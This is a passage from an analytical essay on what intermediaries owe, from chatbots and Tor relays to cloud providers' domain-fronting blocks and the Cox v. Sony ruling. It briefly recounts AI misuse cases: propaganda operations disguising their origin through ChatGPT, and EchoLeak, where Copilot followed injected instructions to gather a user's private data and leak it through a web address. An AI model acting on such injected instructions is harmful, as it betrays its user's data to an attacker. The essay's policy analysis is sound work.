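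Facts in the complaint can undo this protection. If it mentions something said at a meeting that only four employees attended, the starting odds that the worker wrote it are 1 to 3, and the same two habits raise the probability to 84%. A faithful rewrite would still mention the meeting, so to protect the worker properly, the chatbot would have to point out the detail and suggest removing it.

Language can also reveal a writer's country. The people promoting the Burke Institute told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. But the institute's website, which they had not written with ChatGPT, had an article that called a German government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, after its parties' colours, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. OpenAI took the phrase as a sign of machine translation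 from a Slavic original.

A model leaves its own traces in the text it rewrites. Several operators tried to remove the long dashes that readers associate with ChatGPT, and a Ghanaian news site published an article garbled by the missing dashes. OpenAI caught all of these operations, so they don't show how often a disguise succeeds.

The rewrite also creates a new record with the AI provider. Readers of the Burke Institute's posts saw English comments, while OpenAI's records included the Russian requests behind them. An honest writer can also use a chatbot to stay anonymous by disguising their style so that their employer can't recognise it, but the provider may hold the original, the disguised version and the account that links them.

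### Four people with almost the same request

Four users might each ask a chatbot to put a text into plain English without changing the meaning. A court interpreter has a Spanish phone message that is evidence in a trial. A nurse has a memo about falsified patient records and wants to send it to a regulator without being recognised. A man has a Spanish message that a friend asked him to pass on to the friend's ex-wife. An employee of a propaganda office has a batch of Russian comments about an election.

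The interpreter and the man may even have the same text, such as "I know what time the children leave school." In the trial, it is evidence of a threat, and a model that refused to translate it or softened it could mislead the court. Sent through a friend, it may be a threat that the model helps to deliver, or a father's confirmation that he can collect the children. The text shows that the message could frighten someone, but not who sent it, what happened between the parents or why it is going through a third person.

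OpenAI's presumption is that the model should translate for both users, which is right as long as neither gives more context. If the man adds that a court has barred his friend from contacting her, the model should refuse, because he is now asking for help breaking the order, and the exception for transformed text doesn't override the rule against that.

A middle course is to translate the sentence and mention that the recipient may take it as a threat. The interpreter loses nothing, and a sender who hadn't considered how it might be read may decide not to send the message. This fits the approach in the new edition that Mowshowitz quotes, where the model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email but leaves the decision to the user.

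Many people have good reason to hide something about themselves in writing, including the nurse, whose request looks the most suspicious of the four because she openly wants to conceal who wrote the memo. A Russian emigrant applying for jobs in Berlin might give ChatGPT the same instruction that the Burke Institute's promoters gave it. A model that refused every request for disguise would fail the nurse and the emigrant, while the propaganda office could avoid refusal by asking for natural English without mentioning disguise.

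The model's memory may endanger the nurse more than its suspicion does. ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations, in which she may have mentioned her ward or her shifts. Cornelißen describes an example in the October 2026 edition. A woman had told the model that she was pregnant, and a draft to her colleagues must not reveal this. By the same principle, the memo should not mention the nurse's ward unless she includes it herself.

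The propaganda employee's comments may contain nothing objectionable, and any one of them could come from a sincere voter. A batch of seven in different voices is more suspicious, though a novelist or a teacher preparing a lesson on propaganda could want that too. The best evidence often comes from the same user's other requests. One member of the Rudnev operation asked ChatGPT for help with instructions that required each fake account to post 20 times a day. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that had ChatGPT polish work reports revealing how they tried to avoid detection. An investigator reviewing the account would find this kind of evidence, which a model that sees only the comments would miss.

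### The argument for refusing

The case for refusing to transform a suspicious text rests on three premises:

1. The text will harm someone.
2. The model contributes to the harm by translating or rewriting the text.
3. The harm will not happen if the model refuses.

The model can rarely verify the first premise. Even when text comes from a real propaganda operation, the harm depends on what happens later. Two of the Rybar tweets came from the same prompt, but one reached thousands of times as many people because of who posted it. The premise is much more certain when the text is plainly a threat and the user says it is going to the victim.

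OpenAI's claim that a transformed text adds little risk is an objection to the second premise. It holds for the poison recipe but not for the propaganda office, which uses the model to sound convincingly local. Another objection, that somebody else would have done the translation anyway, is a poor excuse for anyone who knows what is going on, since a getaway driver is guilty even if the robbers had another driver available. But a taxi driver who unknowingly takes the robbers home has done nothing wrong, and a model with no sign of the user's purpose is closer to the taxi driver. The provider can no longer plead ignorance if it leaves the accounts open after its investigators have matched the texts to a network of fake accounts.

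The third premise has a real counterexample. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's reports also described running Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on the operation's own machines, where no outside provider could refuse requests.

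The campaign did badly, but the refusal may have had little to do with that. The most-watched YouTube video OpenAI found from the campaign had four views, and the user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. Nobody knows whether ChatGPT's help would have made the campaign more effective.

OpenAI learned from the polished reports about a much wider effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. If the model had refused to edit them, the user might have left before OpenAI learned as much. This suggests that a provider may lose evidence when its model refuses, but that is a weak reason to keep helping, because the edits also made it a little easier to harass dissidents.

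Refusal has a better chance of working on the man with the message for his friend's former wife. He has no staff or model of his own, and he may never have considered that he was delivering a threat. He could still use another translation program, but a refusal or a warning would give him a reason to stop and think.

Even if all three premises were true of some requests, a general policy of refusal would need a fourth, that it wouldn't do more harm to everyone else. The propaganda office can switch to Qwen the same afternoon, but the nurse may not know how to run a model on her own computer. If the chatbot refuses, she must either send the memo in her own recognisable style or keep quiet about the records.

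## Open mail relays and Tor exit relays

In the 1990s, the people who ran mail servers had to decide whether to keep relaying strangers' messages, and they could stop with little harm to honest users. The volunteers who run Tor, a network for using the internet anonymously, face a similar decision, but stopping would do much more harm to the people who depend on them.

### Mail servers that forwarded anything

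On many early networks, the sender's computer had no direct connection to the recipient's, so it sent the message over a telephone line to another machine, which stored it and passed it on. Internet mail servers continued to relay messages for other machines. Until the 1990s, they were often open relays by default, meaning they accepted mail from anyone and forwarded it to anyone.

Open relays let spammers send mail through a stranger's server, so that it seemed to come from a respectable university or business and the stranger paid for the delivery. Lindberg (1999), in *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs*, gives the example of an American spammer who uses a Swedish server to reach people in the United States, which makes it extremely difficult to win damages. Recipients who blocked the Swedish server would also lose its legitimate mail.

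Lindberg's memo, better known as RFC 2505, told the makers of mail software to let servers refuse unauthorised relaying. A machine delivering mail gives its own name, the sender's address and the recipient's address before it sends any text. Spammers can easily forge the first two. Lindberg's rule therefore uses only the recipient's address and the identity of the connecting machine, mainly its numerical internet address:

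1. If the recipient is at a domain the server handles mail for, accept the message.
2. If the server's owner has authorised the connecting machine, accept it.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

Under this rule, a university's server would accept email from anywhere to one of its professors, and from a professor's office to anywhere, but not email between two outsiders. The server applies the rule before the text arrives, so it doesn't read the message or store a copy, and it treats personal messages and advertisements the same way.

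Lindberg also wanted every server to stamp each message with the time and the connecting machine's address, and to keep logs, so that an internet company could work out which customer had sent the spam. Administrators needed these records to trace the mail, but they did not need its contents.

### Testing and blocking open relays

Anyone could test whether a server was an open relay without seeing any of its users' messages. The tester connected from outside and tried to send a message through the server to a mailbox elsewhere. If the message arrived, the server was an open relay.

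Blocklists gave administrators a strong incentive to close open relays. A receiving server can check the internet address of any machine that contacts it against a published list, and reject the mail if the address is there. One early list, ORBS, which Alan Brown ran in New Zealand, covered open relays, so administrators who left a relay open risked having their users' mail rejected. Software makers also changed their defaults so that new servers no longer started out as open relays.

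The lists drew many complaints. ORBS tested servers without permission, sometimes repeatedly, and some administrators said it continued after they asked it to stop. Another list, SPEWS, deliberately included wide blocks of addresses around a spammer to pressure the spammer's internet company, which also blocked neighbours who had sent no spam. SPEWS had anonymous operators and no formal appeals process, and a Florida lawyer who sued the operators called them "vigilantes of the Internet".

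Some administrators objected to the rule itself. In *ORBS (Re: Scanning)*, a post to a mailing list for network operators, Halmu (2001) pointed out that RFC 2505 was only a statement of best practice and compared it to a health warning about one's favourite vice. Halmu was right that the memo had no legal force, but the comparison to a private vice is poor because an open relay sends spam to other people.

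Lindberg had warned that the rule would not stop spam. Even if 99% of servers adopted it at once, spammers would find the remaining 1%, or connect directly to each recipient's server. The rule was meant to make spammers use their own machines, which others could trace and block. Many took over other people's computers instead. SORBS, a blocklist that opened to the public in 2002 with 78,000 relays, soon listed more than three million machines that spammers were believed to have compromised.

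Still, closing the relays was worthwhile because honest people gave up little. Travellers could send mail through their home server by logging in to it. Some correctly addressed mail could bounce, especially when it passed between different kinds of mail system, so Lindberg suggested that servers should usually give a temporary refusal. The sender's machine then keeps the message and tries again later, which gives the administrator time to correct a mistake before anyone loses mail.

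### What each Tor relay knows

Tor sends a user's traffic through three relays, chosen from about 9,500 that volunteers run around the world. The user's software wraps the data in layers of encryption, and each relay removes one. Dejaeghere, Goffaux and colleagues (2026), in *Sociotechnical Aspects of Tor Relay Rejection*, explain how this divides the information:

1. The guard relay receives the user's connection. It knows the user's internet address but not the destination.
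2. The middle relay knows only the two relays on either side of it.
3. The exit relay contacts the website. It knows the destination but not the user's address.

Someone who controlled both the guard and the exit could try to match the traffic at each end. The software therefore won't put two relays on the same path if they have the same declared operator or are in the same range of internet addresses.

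A website visited through Tor receives only the exit relay's address. If a Tor user tries thousands of passwords on a site, the complaint therefore goes to the volunteer who runs the exit relay or to the company that hosts it. *exit node experience* describes a complaint its operator received within a week, about mass attempts to guess passwords on a Russian hosting service. *Running a Tor Exit Node for fun and e-mails*, by another operator, explains that many hosting companies prohibit exit relays because such complaints can damage their network's reputation.

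The police sometimes visit people who host exit relays, too. Sophos reported that detectives in Seattle traced child abuse images to the home of Jan Bultmann and David Robinson, who hosted one. The couple handed over their passwords, and the detectives found no such images and made no arrests.

Operators can reduce these problems with an exit policy, a published list of the connections their relay will make outside the Tor network. A policy can specify destinations and ports, the numbered channels used for different kinds of traffic such as mail or web pages. Users' software reads the policies and avoids exits that would refuse a connection. The Tor Project, which develops the software, says in *How to contribute bandwidth to Tor safely* that the default policy allows web browsing but restricts mail because of the potential for abuse. An operator can also refuse all outside connections and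 carry traffic only between other relays.

The mail restriction is much like Lindberg's rule, since it closes a whole type of connection without examining any message. It is effective because nearly every exit applies it. The *Abuse FAQ for Tor Server Operators* notes that an operator who allowed outgoing mail could just as easily set up an open mail relay without Tor. By contrast, blocking one website at one exit only makes the user's software choose a different exit.

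### A conviction in Graz

In November 2012, police in Graz, Austria, raided the flat of William Weber, who ran a Tor exit relay that somebody had used for illegal material. In June 2014, a court there gave Weber, then 22, a three-month sentence with three years' probation. *Austrian Court Sentenced a Tor Exit Node Operator* (husovec.eu, 2014), which relies on an Austrian news site, described the offence as aiding the distribution of child pornography by operating the relay.

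That made it sound as if running an exit was a crime in Austria, but others soon disputed this. In *Tor Exit Operator convicted in Austrian lower court* (2014), a Tor mailing list discussion, a relay operator from the same city insisted that running an exit was legal and that the court had not convicted Weber for it. The security writer Bruce Schneier had also passed on the story in *Legal Attacks Against Tor* (2014), but added a note the next day that it seemed to be wrong.

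Weber did not fight the case. In the same discussion, MacLemon (2014) quotes Moritz Bartl of torservers.net, who had asked several lawyers and reported that the case would have been very easy to defend. An undefended case in a lower court is weak evidence of how other judges would rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, said in an older version of *The Tor Challenge* that it knew of nobody who had been sued, prosecuted or convicted for running a relay, though it acknowledged that police sometimes investigated operators by mistake.

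### How much of Tor's use is harmful

In 2016 Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attack, announced that 94% of the requests it received through Tor were malicious. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, explained in *The Trouble with Tor* that this meant automated requests designed to harm its customers, such as comment spam, password guessing and scans for security holes. The figure didn't include people reading controversial pages.

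In *The Trouble with CloudFlare*, the Tor Project called the figure unlikely and asked how Cloudflare had calculated it. The Tor Project suspected that the company was labelling all traffic from an internet address as malicious if that address had ever sent spam. Thousands of people may share an exit relay's address, so a single spammer could cause all their traffic to be labelled malicious.

Even if Cloudflare counted correctly, its 94% is a share of requests, and the share of users could be much smaller. One reader commented under the Tor Project's reply that a single security scan might send 50,000 requests in a few hours. If a hundred other people each sent 32 requests through Tor in the same period, the scanner would account for 94% of the 53,200 requests, although the other hundred users had done nothing wrong.

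The Tor Project also cited a finding by Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare, that visitors from Tor addresses were about as likely as other visitors to click on an advertisement and buy something. The two companies' findings could both be true, because scanners send huge numbers of requests but don't buy anything.

Cloudflare's response affected everyone who used Tor. The company gave each address a threat score and often made visitors from high-scoring exits solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Grooten's *To make Tor work better on the web* (2016) observed that Tor users found many sites inaccessible or behind difficult CAPTCHAs. According to research the Tor Project cited, an exit typically took 30 days to get a bad reputation and then kept it until the study ended. Cloudflare could have identified well-behaved visitors by tracking their browsers across sites, but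 Prince thought that would be "creepy" and would sacrifice their anonymity. SecurityWeek's *Tor Urges Sites to Switch CDNs* reported that the Tor Project advised website owners to let Tor users in or change provider.

In a later study, *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately in free countries*, Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020) tried to count people using data collected from guard relays during 2019. Guard relay data doesn't show which website someone is visiting, so they used connections to onion services, which are sites that exist only inside Tor, as a substitute measure of harmful use. Earlier research had found that much of the traffic to these sites went to drug markets and child abuse images.

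On an average day in an average country, about 6.7% of Tor's users connected to onion services. The share was 7.8% in countries that the research group Freedom House rates as free, 6.7% in those it rates as partly free and 4.8% in those it rates as not free. Lindner concludes in *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?* that Tor's harms fall more heavily on free countries, while people under repressive governments get a disproportionate share of its benefits.

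The substitute misclassifies both harmless and harmful users. Facebook has an onion service, so a user reading messages from relatives there would count as potentially harmful. The password guesser would count as harmless, because the attack goes through an exit relay to an ordinary website. Lindner accepts that some onion services are fine and some ordinary websites are not.

Cloudflare's 94% and the study's 6.7% don't contradict each other. Cloudflare counted requests that came out of exit relays, while traffic to onion services never leaves Tor, so it doesn't pass through an exit relay and exit operators can't filter it.

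Newer work has focused on the content of onion services. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* (2024) analyzed onion sites and searches on Ahmia, a search engine for them. It found that child abuse material was widely available and that users searched for it. It also cites a 2013 survey in which 206 of 1,171 onion services, or 17.6%, shared such material. That proportion is horrifying, but it doesn't measure how many Tor users visit those sites.

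### Should exit operators filter?

An exit operator knows from complaints that some of the traffic does harm. Running an exit is voluntary, so an operator who continues is choosing to help strangers whose purposes they can't check. The owners of the attacked websites never agreed to put up with attacks so that other people could be anonymous, and many don't want to. Prince reported that far more of Cloudflare's customers had manually entered Tor's addresses to block them than to allow them. On this view, anyone who knows that part of what they carry is harmful ought to filter it out.

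Knowing what share of connections is harmful doesn't identify which ones are. The operator of an exit relay can't see who is connecting, and so can't ban a person. The operator could inspect the content, but can't read encrypted web traffic. A content filter would therefore mostly expose people whose connections were unencrypted, and would hardly affect a careful criminal.

In August 2026, intruders broke into volunteers' servers, and on 2 October they began intercepting traffic at 333 Tor exit relays, about a tenth of all exits. Cimpanu (2026), in *Hacker hijacks 10% of Tor exit nodes*, reported that they also downgraded email connections so they could read the messages. An operator who checked content for good reasons would need the same access to traffic, and would be collecting material that a thief or a government could take.

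The Tor Project stopped an attack on Tor users without reading anyone's messages. An engineer logging in to a remote server through Tor received a warning that the server's identity had changed. KABA.CX's *How I got over 300 Tor exit nodes removed* (2026), the engineer's own account, describes how the Tor Project contacted the operators of the relays involved and marked the relays as bad exits, so users' software stopped choosing them as exits. All of them were offline by 5 October. The Tor Project says it cannot and does not monitor individual users, but it can remove relays used to attack them. As with EchoLeak, the victim was the user, who had good reason to help stop the attack.

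The Tor Project could in theory redesign the network to make abusers traceable. Ahmad (2020), in *Addressing Anonymous Abuses*, surveyed 75 Tor users about proposed schemes for removing abusers' anonymity or limiting their access to websites. Any scheme for unmasking abusers requires someone to decide who counts as one, and a repressive government might include dissidents. A dissident might reasonably stop using Tor as soon as such a mechanism existed, even if nobody had yet misused it.

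Tor also couldn't protect people in repressive countries while refusing everyone else. The operator of an exit relay can't tell which country a user is in. The operator of a guard relay usually can, but can't tell what the user is doing. If guard relays refused everyone in free countries, they would turn away about 92 people who weren't using onion services for every 8 who were. The remaining users would also have fewer people to hide among.

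Filtering would also burden the volunteers who run relays. Most of the 26 operators whom Dejaeghere and colleagues interviewed ran five relays or fewer. One admitted, "I honestly forget I run Tor nodes" until reminded of them. Volunteers like these are in a poor position to judge strangers' traffic, and many would probably shut down their relays rather than filter.

Some measures, such as the mail restriction, reduce harm without exposing anyone. Prince described another, in which a user's browser does a small amount of computing work and receives an anonymous token to show to websites. An ordinary visitor would barely notice the work, while a program sending millions of requests would need a lot of computing power. But the token would not stop one person from downloading abuse images.

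So the protection of other users is a very strong argument against inspecting traffic at exits, but a weaker defence of every feature Tor offers. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objected only to onion services and called the Tor Browser important for individuals' anonymity. The 2020 figures give that position some support, because users in repressive countries connect to onion services less often. But the article also acknowledged that onion services help whistleblowers and give people in those countries freer access to information. Closing onion services would remove these benefits, even though it wouldn't require anyone to read messages.

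### How AI services compare

Tor relay operators' main defense is that Tor divides information so that no relay has both the sender's address and the content. An AI provider can't use this defense, because its model must process the text to answer it, and the provider often has the user's account as well. The provider can therefore inspect the text and has to decide whether it should. If the nurse with the memo about falsified records visits the regulator's website through Tor, one relay has her address and another has the regulator's. If she uses a chatbot to work on the memo, its provider may have both the memo and her account.

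Protecting other users is still a reason to limit what the provider keeps. The nurse would be safer if the provider deleted the memo once the model had answered, or let her use the chatbot without logging in. With either change, the model could still refuse a request whose harmful purpose was obvious.

An assistant that fetches web pages for anonymous visitors, as Copilot and Grok did in Check Point's demonstration, is much more like an open mail relay, because it sends strangers' requests to almost any site from its own address. Lindberg's rule could work for it with few changes. An index of public pages like OpenAI's could replace the list of domains in the first step, and a login could authorise the visitor in the second.

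Outsiders could also test an assistant as they once tested mail servers, by asking it to fetch a page from a site they own and checking whether the request arrives. Spam annoyed its recipients, but an assistant would send stolen data to the intruder's own site, so nobody would complain and testers would have to look for open assistants themselves.

There are far fewer big AI assistants than there were mail servers, so testing all of them would be fairly easy. Employers could then block any that failed, which would pressure providers much as blocklists pressured mail administrators. Lindberg's warning about the last 1% would still hold, since an intruder needs only one open assistant that the victim's network allows.

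## Domain fronting, Cox v. Sony and what network companies owe

A censor who can't read Tor's traffic can still block the machines that carry it. Until 2018, people in several censored countries got around such blocks with domain fronting, which makes traffic for a banned site look like traffic for a popular site on the same cloud network. The cloud companies carried this traffic without agreeing to, much as Copilot carried Check Point's test data. They later stopped domain fronting without reading any messages, but this cut off everyone who used it, whatever their purpose.

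### One connection, two names

Many websites share servers that belong to a cloud company. When a phone opens an encrypted connection to such a server, it first sends the site's name in readable form so that the server can present that site's security certificate. Once the connection is encrypted, the phone sends the name again inside the request. The two names normally match. In domain fronting, the readable name belongs to a popular site and the encrypted name belongs to a site that a censor has blocked. The censor sees only the popular name, while the cloud company decrypts the request and delivers it to the blocked site.

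Signal, an encrypted messaging app, used domain fronting after Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates blocked it. Its traffic there looked like visits to Google. Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, explained in *A letter from Amazon* (moxie0, 2018) that these governments would have had to block google.com to stop Signal, and none was willing to. The app stayed usable in all four countries for about a year and a half, and its users didn't have to change any settings. Tor offered a similar disguise through an add-on called meek.

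Russian state hackers also used meek. Dunwoody (2017), in *APT29 Domain Fronting With TOR*, reported that the group APT29 had been using domain fronting for at least two years to maintain hidden access to victims' networks. The victims' administrators saw what looked like ordinary traffic to Google. Because meek was public, the hackers needed to do little research. A company trying to find intruders faced the same obstacle as a government trying to block Signal, because neither could see where the connection really went.

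### How Google and Amazon ended it

Signal couldn't use domain fronting in Iran because Google interpreted American sanctions as barring it from handling such requests from there. In early 2018, policy groups pressed Google to change its mind. According to moxie0, the lobbying backfired because Google's leaders learned more about domain fronting and began to discuss whether they wanted to provide cover for sites that entire countries wished to block. A month later, Google gave Signal 30 days' notice that it would end domain fronting.

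Google gave a more technical explanation in public. In a statement reproduced in CircleID's *Google Ends Domain-Fronting Feature Used by Censorship Tools* (2018), the company said that fronting had worked only because of "a quirk of our software stack" and that a planned update had ended it. Both accounts could be true, if Google had already planned the update and its leaders decided against making an exception. Signal had some warning, but the Tor developers wrote in the Tor Project's *Domain Fronting Is Critical to the Open Web* that they had received no advance notice.

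Signal next planned to use CloudFront, Amazon's network for delivering websites quickly, and to disguise its traffic as visits to Souq.com, a site that Amazon owned. Signal develops its software in public, and people at Amazon apparently saw the change after someone posted it on a forum for programmers, so Amazon didn't need to inspect any traffic to discover the plan. Amazon threatened to suspend Signal's account for masquerading as another site without permission. Signal disagreed that this broke the rules, because it used only its own security certificate and didn't think it was falsifying where its traffic came from.

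At about the same time, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), announced a technical block on domain fronting. AWS argued in *Enhanced Domain Protections for Amazon CloudFront Requests* that malware could use fronting to evade restrictions and that no customer wants a stranger masquerading as its site. AWS also acknowledged there that nobody could use the technique to impersonate a site, so someone shopping at Souq would still have reached Souq. The owner of a borrowed name had more reason to fear that a government would block the name, and that it would lose its customers because of a dispute it had never agreed to join.

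AWS took about a year to implement the block. It admitted in *Continually Enhancing Domain Security on Amazon CloudFront* that it had found it hard to separate legitimate fronting from abuse automatically. It settled on an ownership check, in which CloudFront returns an error unless the same AWS account owns both the certificate for the connection and the requested site. CloudFront needs both names anyway to deliver the request, so the check doesn't require it to examine what anyone wrote.

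Ownership doesn't show why someone is using domain fronting, though. A company that fronts one of its own sites with another passes the check, while Signal and APT29 would both fail it. Signal would fail even if the other site had agreed to serve as its front, unless the two shared an account. Signal could have used a second site of its own as the front, but a censor could have blocked that site as easily as Signal.

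Lindberg's rule also had mail servers screen connections without reading messages, but travellers it shut out could still send mail by logging in to their home server. Signal's users had no equivalent. moxie0 considered fronting largely finished in the countries where Signal had relied on it, and wrote that the censors "didn't have to do anything but wait". Daniel Kahn Gillmor of the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted in Threatpost, accused Amazon of "acquiescing to their business interests". That seems fair, though those interests included the customers whose domain names strangers were using.

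### Later closures and a cheaper way round

Cloudflare had already banned domain fronting in 2015, according to *Fastly to block domain fronting in 2024* (Cimpanu, 2023). Microsoft, whose Azure cloud Tor had turned to in 2018, followed more slowly. In *Securing our approach to domain fronting within Azure* (2021), Microsoft accepted that some uses supported free communication but gave more weight to abuse by criminals, some of whom had set up their own Azure services for the purpose.

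Azure began blocking fronting on customers' newly created services in November 2022. After customer feedback, it decided to allow mismatched names that belonged to the same Azure subscription, as Microsoft's *General availability* (2023) explains. Microsoft then postponed the block on existing services until January 2024, as *Delaying Domain Front Block on Azure Front Door and CDN services* (2023) announced. The exception met businesses' ordinary technical needs but did not help censored users, who needed a front that belonged to somebody else.

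Fastly, another delivery network, gave the Tor Project four months' warning that it would block domain fronting, in an email that Bocovich (2023) shared with other developers in *Fastly to block domain fronting in February 2024*. Fastly wanted to stop malicious outsiders from using its customers' names. It sent a list of the connections that would be affected and let existing ones continue until their certificates expired. Fifield (2024), in *Graphs of Snowflake bridge bandwidth since March 2024 domain fronting changes*, tracked the effect on Snowflake, which connects censored users to Tor through volunteers' computers. Bandwidth fell more on one of the two servers that handle Snowflake's traffic than on the other, but it didn't come as close to zero there as it had after an earlier switch to a different front.

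People who build such tools have since turned to other parts of the cloud. *CensorLess* (Kang, Sheffey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that passes a censored user's web requests through serverless functions, small programs that a cloud company runs only when called. On AWS, each running copy lasts at most 15 minutes and new copies get new internet addresses, so a censor has no fixed address to block. The system cost less than $3.50 a day even with 300 functions acting as relays, and up to 97% less than the cheapest earlier method.

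Kang and colleagues also found that some serverless services, including Amazon's, still permit domain fronting. They suspect that Amazon leaves it available so that customers can combine serverless functions with CloudFront. CensorLess is a research system and may not be widely used, even though it costs little to run. But it shows that skilled developers still had other options on the same companies' machines after the closures of 2018. Intruders have other options too, as SesameOp's use of an OpenAI account showed. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft gave an estimate of how much abuse its block would prevent, so it is hard to say whether the benefit justified cutting off Signal.

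### Waiting for complaints

Cloud companies handle most other misuse through general rules and complaints. AWS (2021) prohibits illegal or fraudulent activity, violating other people's rights, promoting violence, child sexual exploitation, attacks on computer systems, and spam. Customers may not "facilitate or allow others" to do these things either. A small company that runs a chatbot on AWS is therefore answerable to AWS for what the chatbot's users do, and AWS may consider the company's efforts to prevent or find abuse.

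The policy lets AWS investigate any suspected violation and remove or disable the material involved, but it doesn't commit AWS to searching for violations. An archived version of its customer terms gave customers two business days after a notice to remove prohibited content, though AWS could act without notice in some cases, such as when the content was illegal.

A person who complains to AWS has to supply the evidence. It asks for the web address of an objectionable page, the full text and technical header of an abusive email, or, for an attack on a network, logs showing the times and the machines at each end. This protects privacy quite well, because the recipient of a threatening email chooses to hand it over and AWS doesn't have to search anyone's mail. AWS tells the complainant when it has finished investigating but doesn't share the details, so outsiders can't easily judge how well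 the system works.

Complaints work best when victims can see the harm and where it came from, as recipients of spam can. APT29's victims had logs of connections to Google, which gave them nothing to complain about until they found the malware. Victims of a relay through an AI service have the same problem. OpenAI closed the account SesameOp used after Microsoft found the malware. A teenager's parents have no such evidence about a birthday greeting, and neither does the employer of someone who hides client names in a poem.

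### The legal minimum

Since 1998, American copyright law has protected companies that only transmit material. Under section 512(a) of the copyright statute, a company isn't liable for damages over infringing material that passes through its network if someone else starts the transmission, the process is automatic, and the company neither chooses the recipients nor changes the content. It may keep copies only for as long as is reasonably necessary for the transmission. The company must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. It doesn't have to monitor its network to qualify.

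The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has a similar rule for "mere conduits", but it covers illegal information of every kind. Article 4 excuses a company that transmits its users' information on three conditions, which legalblog.ie's *Intermediaries’ Liability* sets out. The company must not:

- initiate the transmission
- select the receiver
- select or modify the information

Article 6 covers hosts, which are companies that store information for their users. A host isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but once it knows, it must quickly remove the material or block access to it. For example, a web host that learns of a page selling stolen passwords must take it down to keep its protection. A mere conduit has no general duty to act on what it knows. Courts and authorities can order either kind of company to stop a particular infringement.

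Article 8, reproduced in Eduverse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring*, bars governments from imposing a general duty on these companies to monitor what they transmit or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. A company may still look voluntarily, and under Article 7 it doesn't lose its protection merely because it investigates in good faith. But a host that looks may find something and then have to act, which still gives a cautious company some reason not to search.

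All these rules give companies an automatic defence. A company that fails to meet the conditions loses it, but someone suing the company must still show that it broke some other law.

### Cox v. Sony

In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what a carrier owes when it keeps serving customers it has reason to suspect. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor, a firm that traced illegal song sharing to particular internet connections and sent Cox 163,148 notices over about two years.

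Cox sent a subscriber a warning after the second notice. Further notices led to temporary suspensions, which lasted until the subscriber responded or called. After 13 notices, Cox could close the account. It closed only 32 accounts for infringement during the period, but cut off hundreds of thousands of subscribers for not paying their bills. Sony also pointed to messages in which Cox employees seemed to care more about revenue than about acting on the notices. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement that MarkMonitor identified.

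A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion for 10,017 works, or nearly $100,000 each. An appeals court threw out the sum but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to its subscribers' infringement. It reasoned that supplying a product is enough for liability if the supplier knows the recipient will use it to infringe.

On 25 March 2026, all nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. The file-sharing companies in the 2005 *Grokster* case encouraged infringement by promoting their software for copying music. Sony benefited from the second test in 1984, when the Court found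 that its Betamax video recorder had lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later.

Internet access has lawful uses and Cox had discouraged infringement, so Cox was not liable merely for knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it. The music companies objected that this left the section 512 safe harbour with no purpose, because a carrier that isn't liable doesn't need protection. Thomas answered that the law created extra defences but no new liability. Cox won even though an earlier ruling had barred it from using the safe harbour for the period in question.

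Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule far too narrow. She wrote that under this rule a carrier could safely sell a connection to a customer who admitted that another company had cut him off after years of piracy. Cox could also stop sending warnings, and its lawyer had conceded that the safe harbour would no longer have any effect.

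Sotomayor would have asked whether Cox had aided and abetted the infringement, which also requires intent. She argued that a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge, as when a person hands a gun to someone they know will shoot somebody. But Cox didn't know enough, because each notice identified only a connection, and the infringer might have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's customers were smaller internet companies with thousands of users of their own.

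Before *Cox v. Sony*, lower courts had allowed liability when a company knew of infringement and materially contributed to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), law professor Ochoa concludes that the majority "seemingly rejected" that test. Bloomberg Law, in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (2026), expected the ruling to affect a similar suit seeking up to $2.6 billion from Verizon.

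Still, this is a copyright case about contributory liability only. It doesn't decide who is responsible when a service carries commands to malware or a threat to someone's former wife. In such cases, American courts may look to the law on aiding and abetting, which the Supreme Court applied to social media companies in 2023. Relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack had sued over ISIS material on the companies' platforms. The Court rejected the claim because the companies had given that material no special treatment and hadn't knowingly taken part in the attack.

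### Can an AI service be a mere conduit?

Whether a company calls itself an AI company makes no difference under these rules, so the answer probably depends on what its service does with a message. SesameOp's operator left encrypted orders in an OpenAI account, and the malware collected them unchanged. That looks like hosting under Article 6, as does the flatmates' note about the rent. OpenAI couldn't have read the orders, but once Microsoft had told it what they were, it would have needed to act quickly to keep a host's protection, and it did disable the account.

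Fetching a web page is harder to classify. In the cat-site test, the user was a program that chose the page and supplied the data sent to it. Copilot and Grok behaved rather like conduits up to that point, but they then summarised the page, so they selected and modified what came back. An agent that picks the website itself also selects the receiver. In EchoLeak, Copilot followed a stranger's instructions to gather the user's private material and put it into a web address, so Microsoft could hardly argue that it had merely passed on what its user sent.

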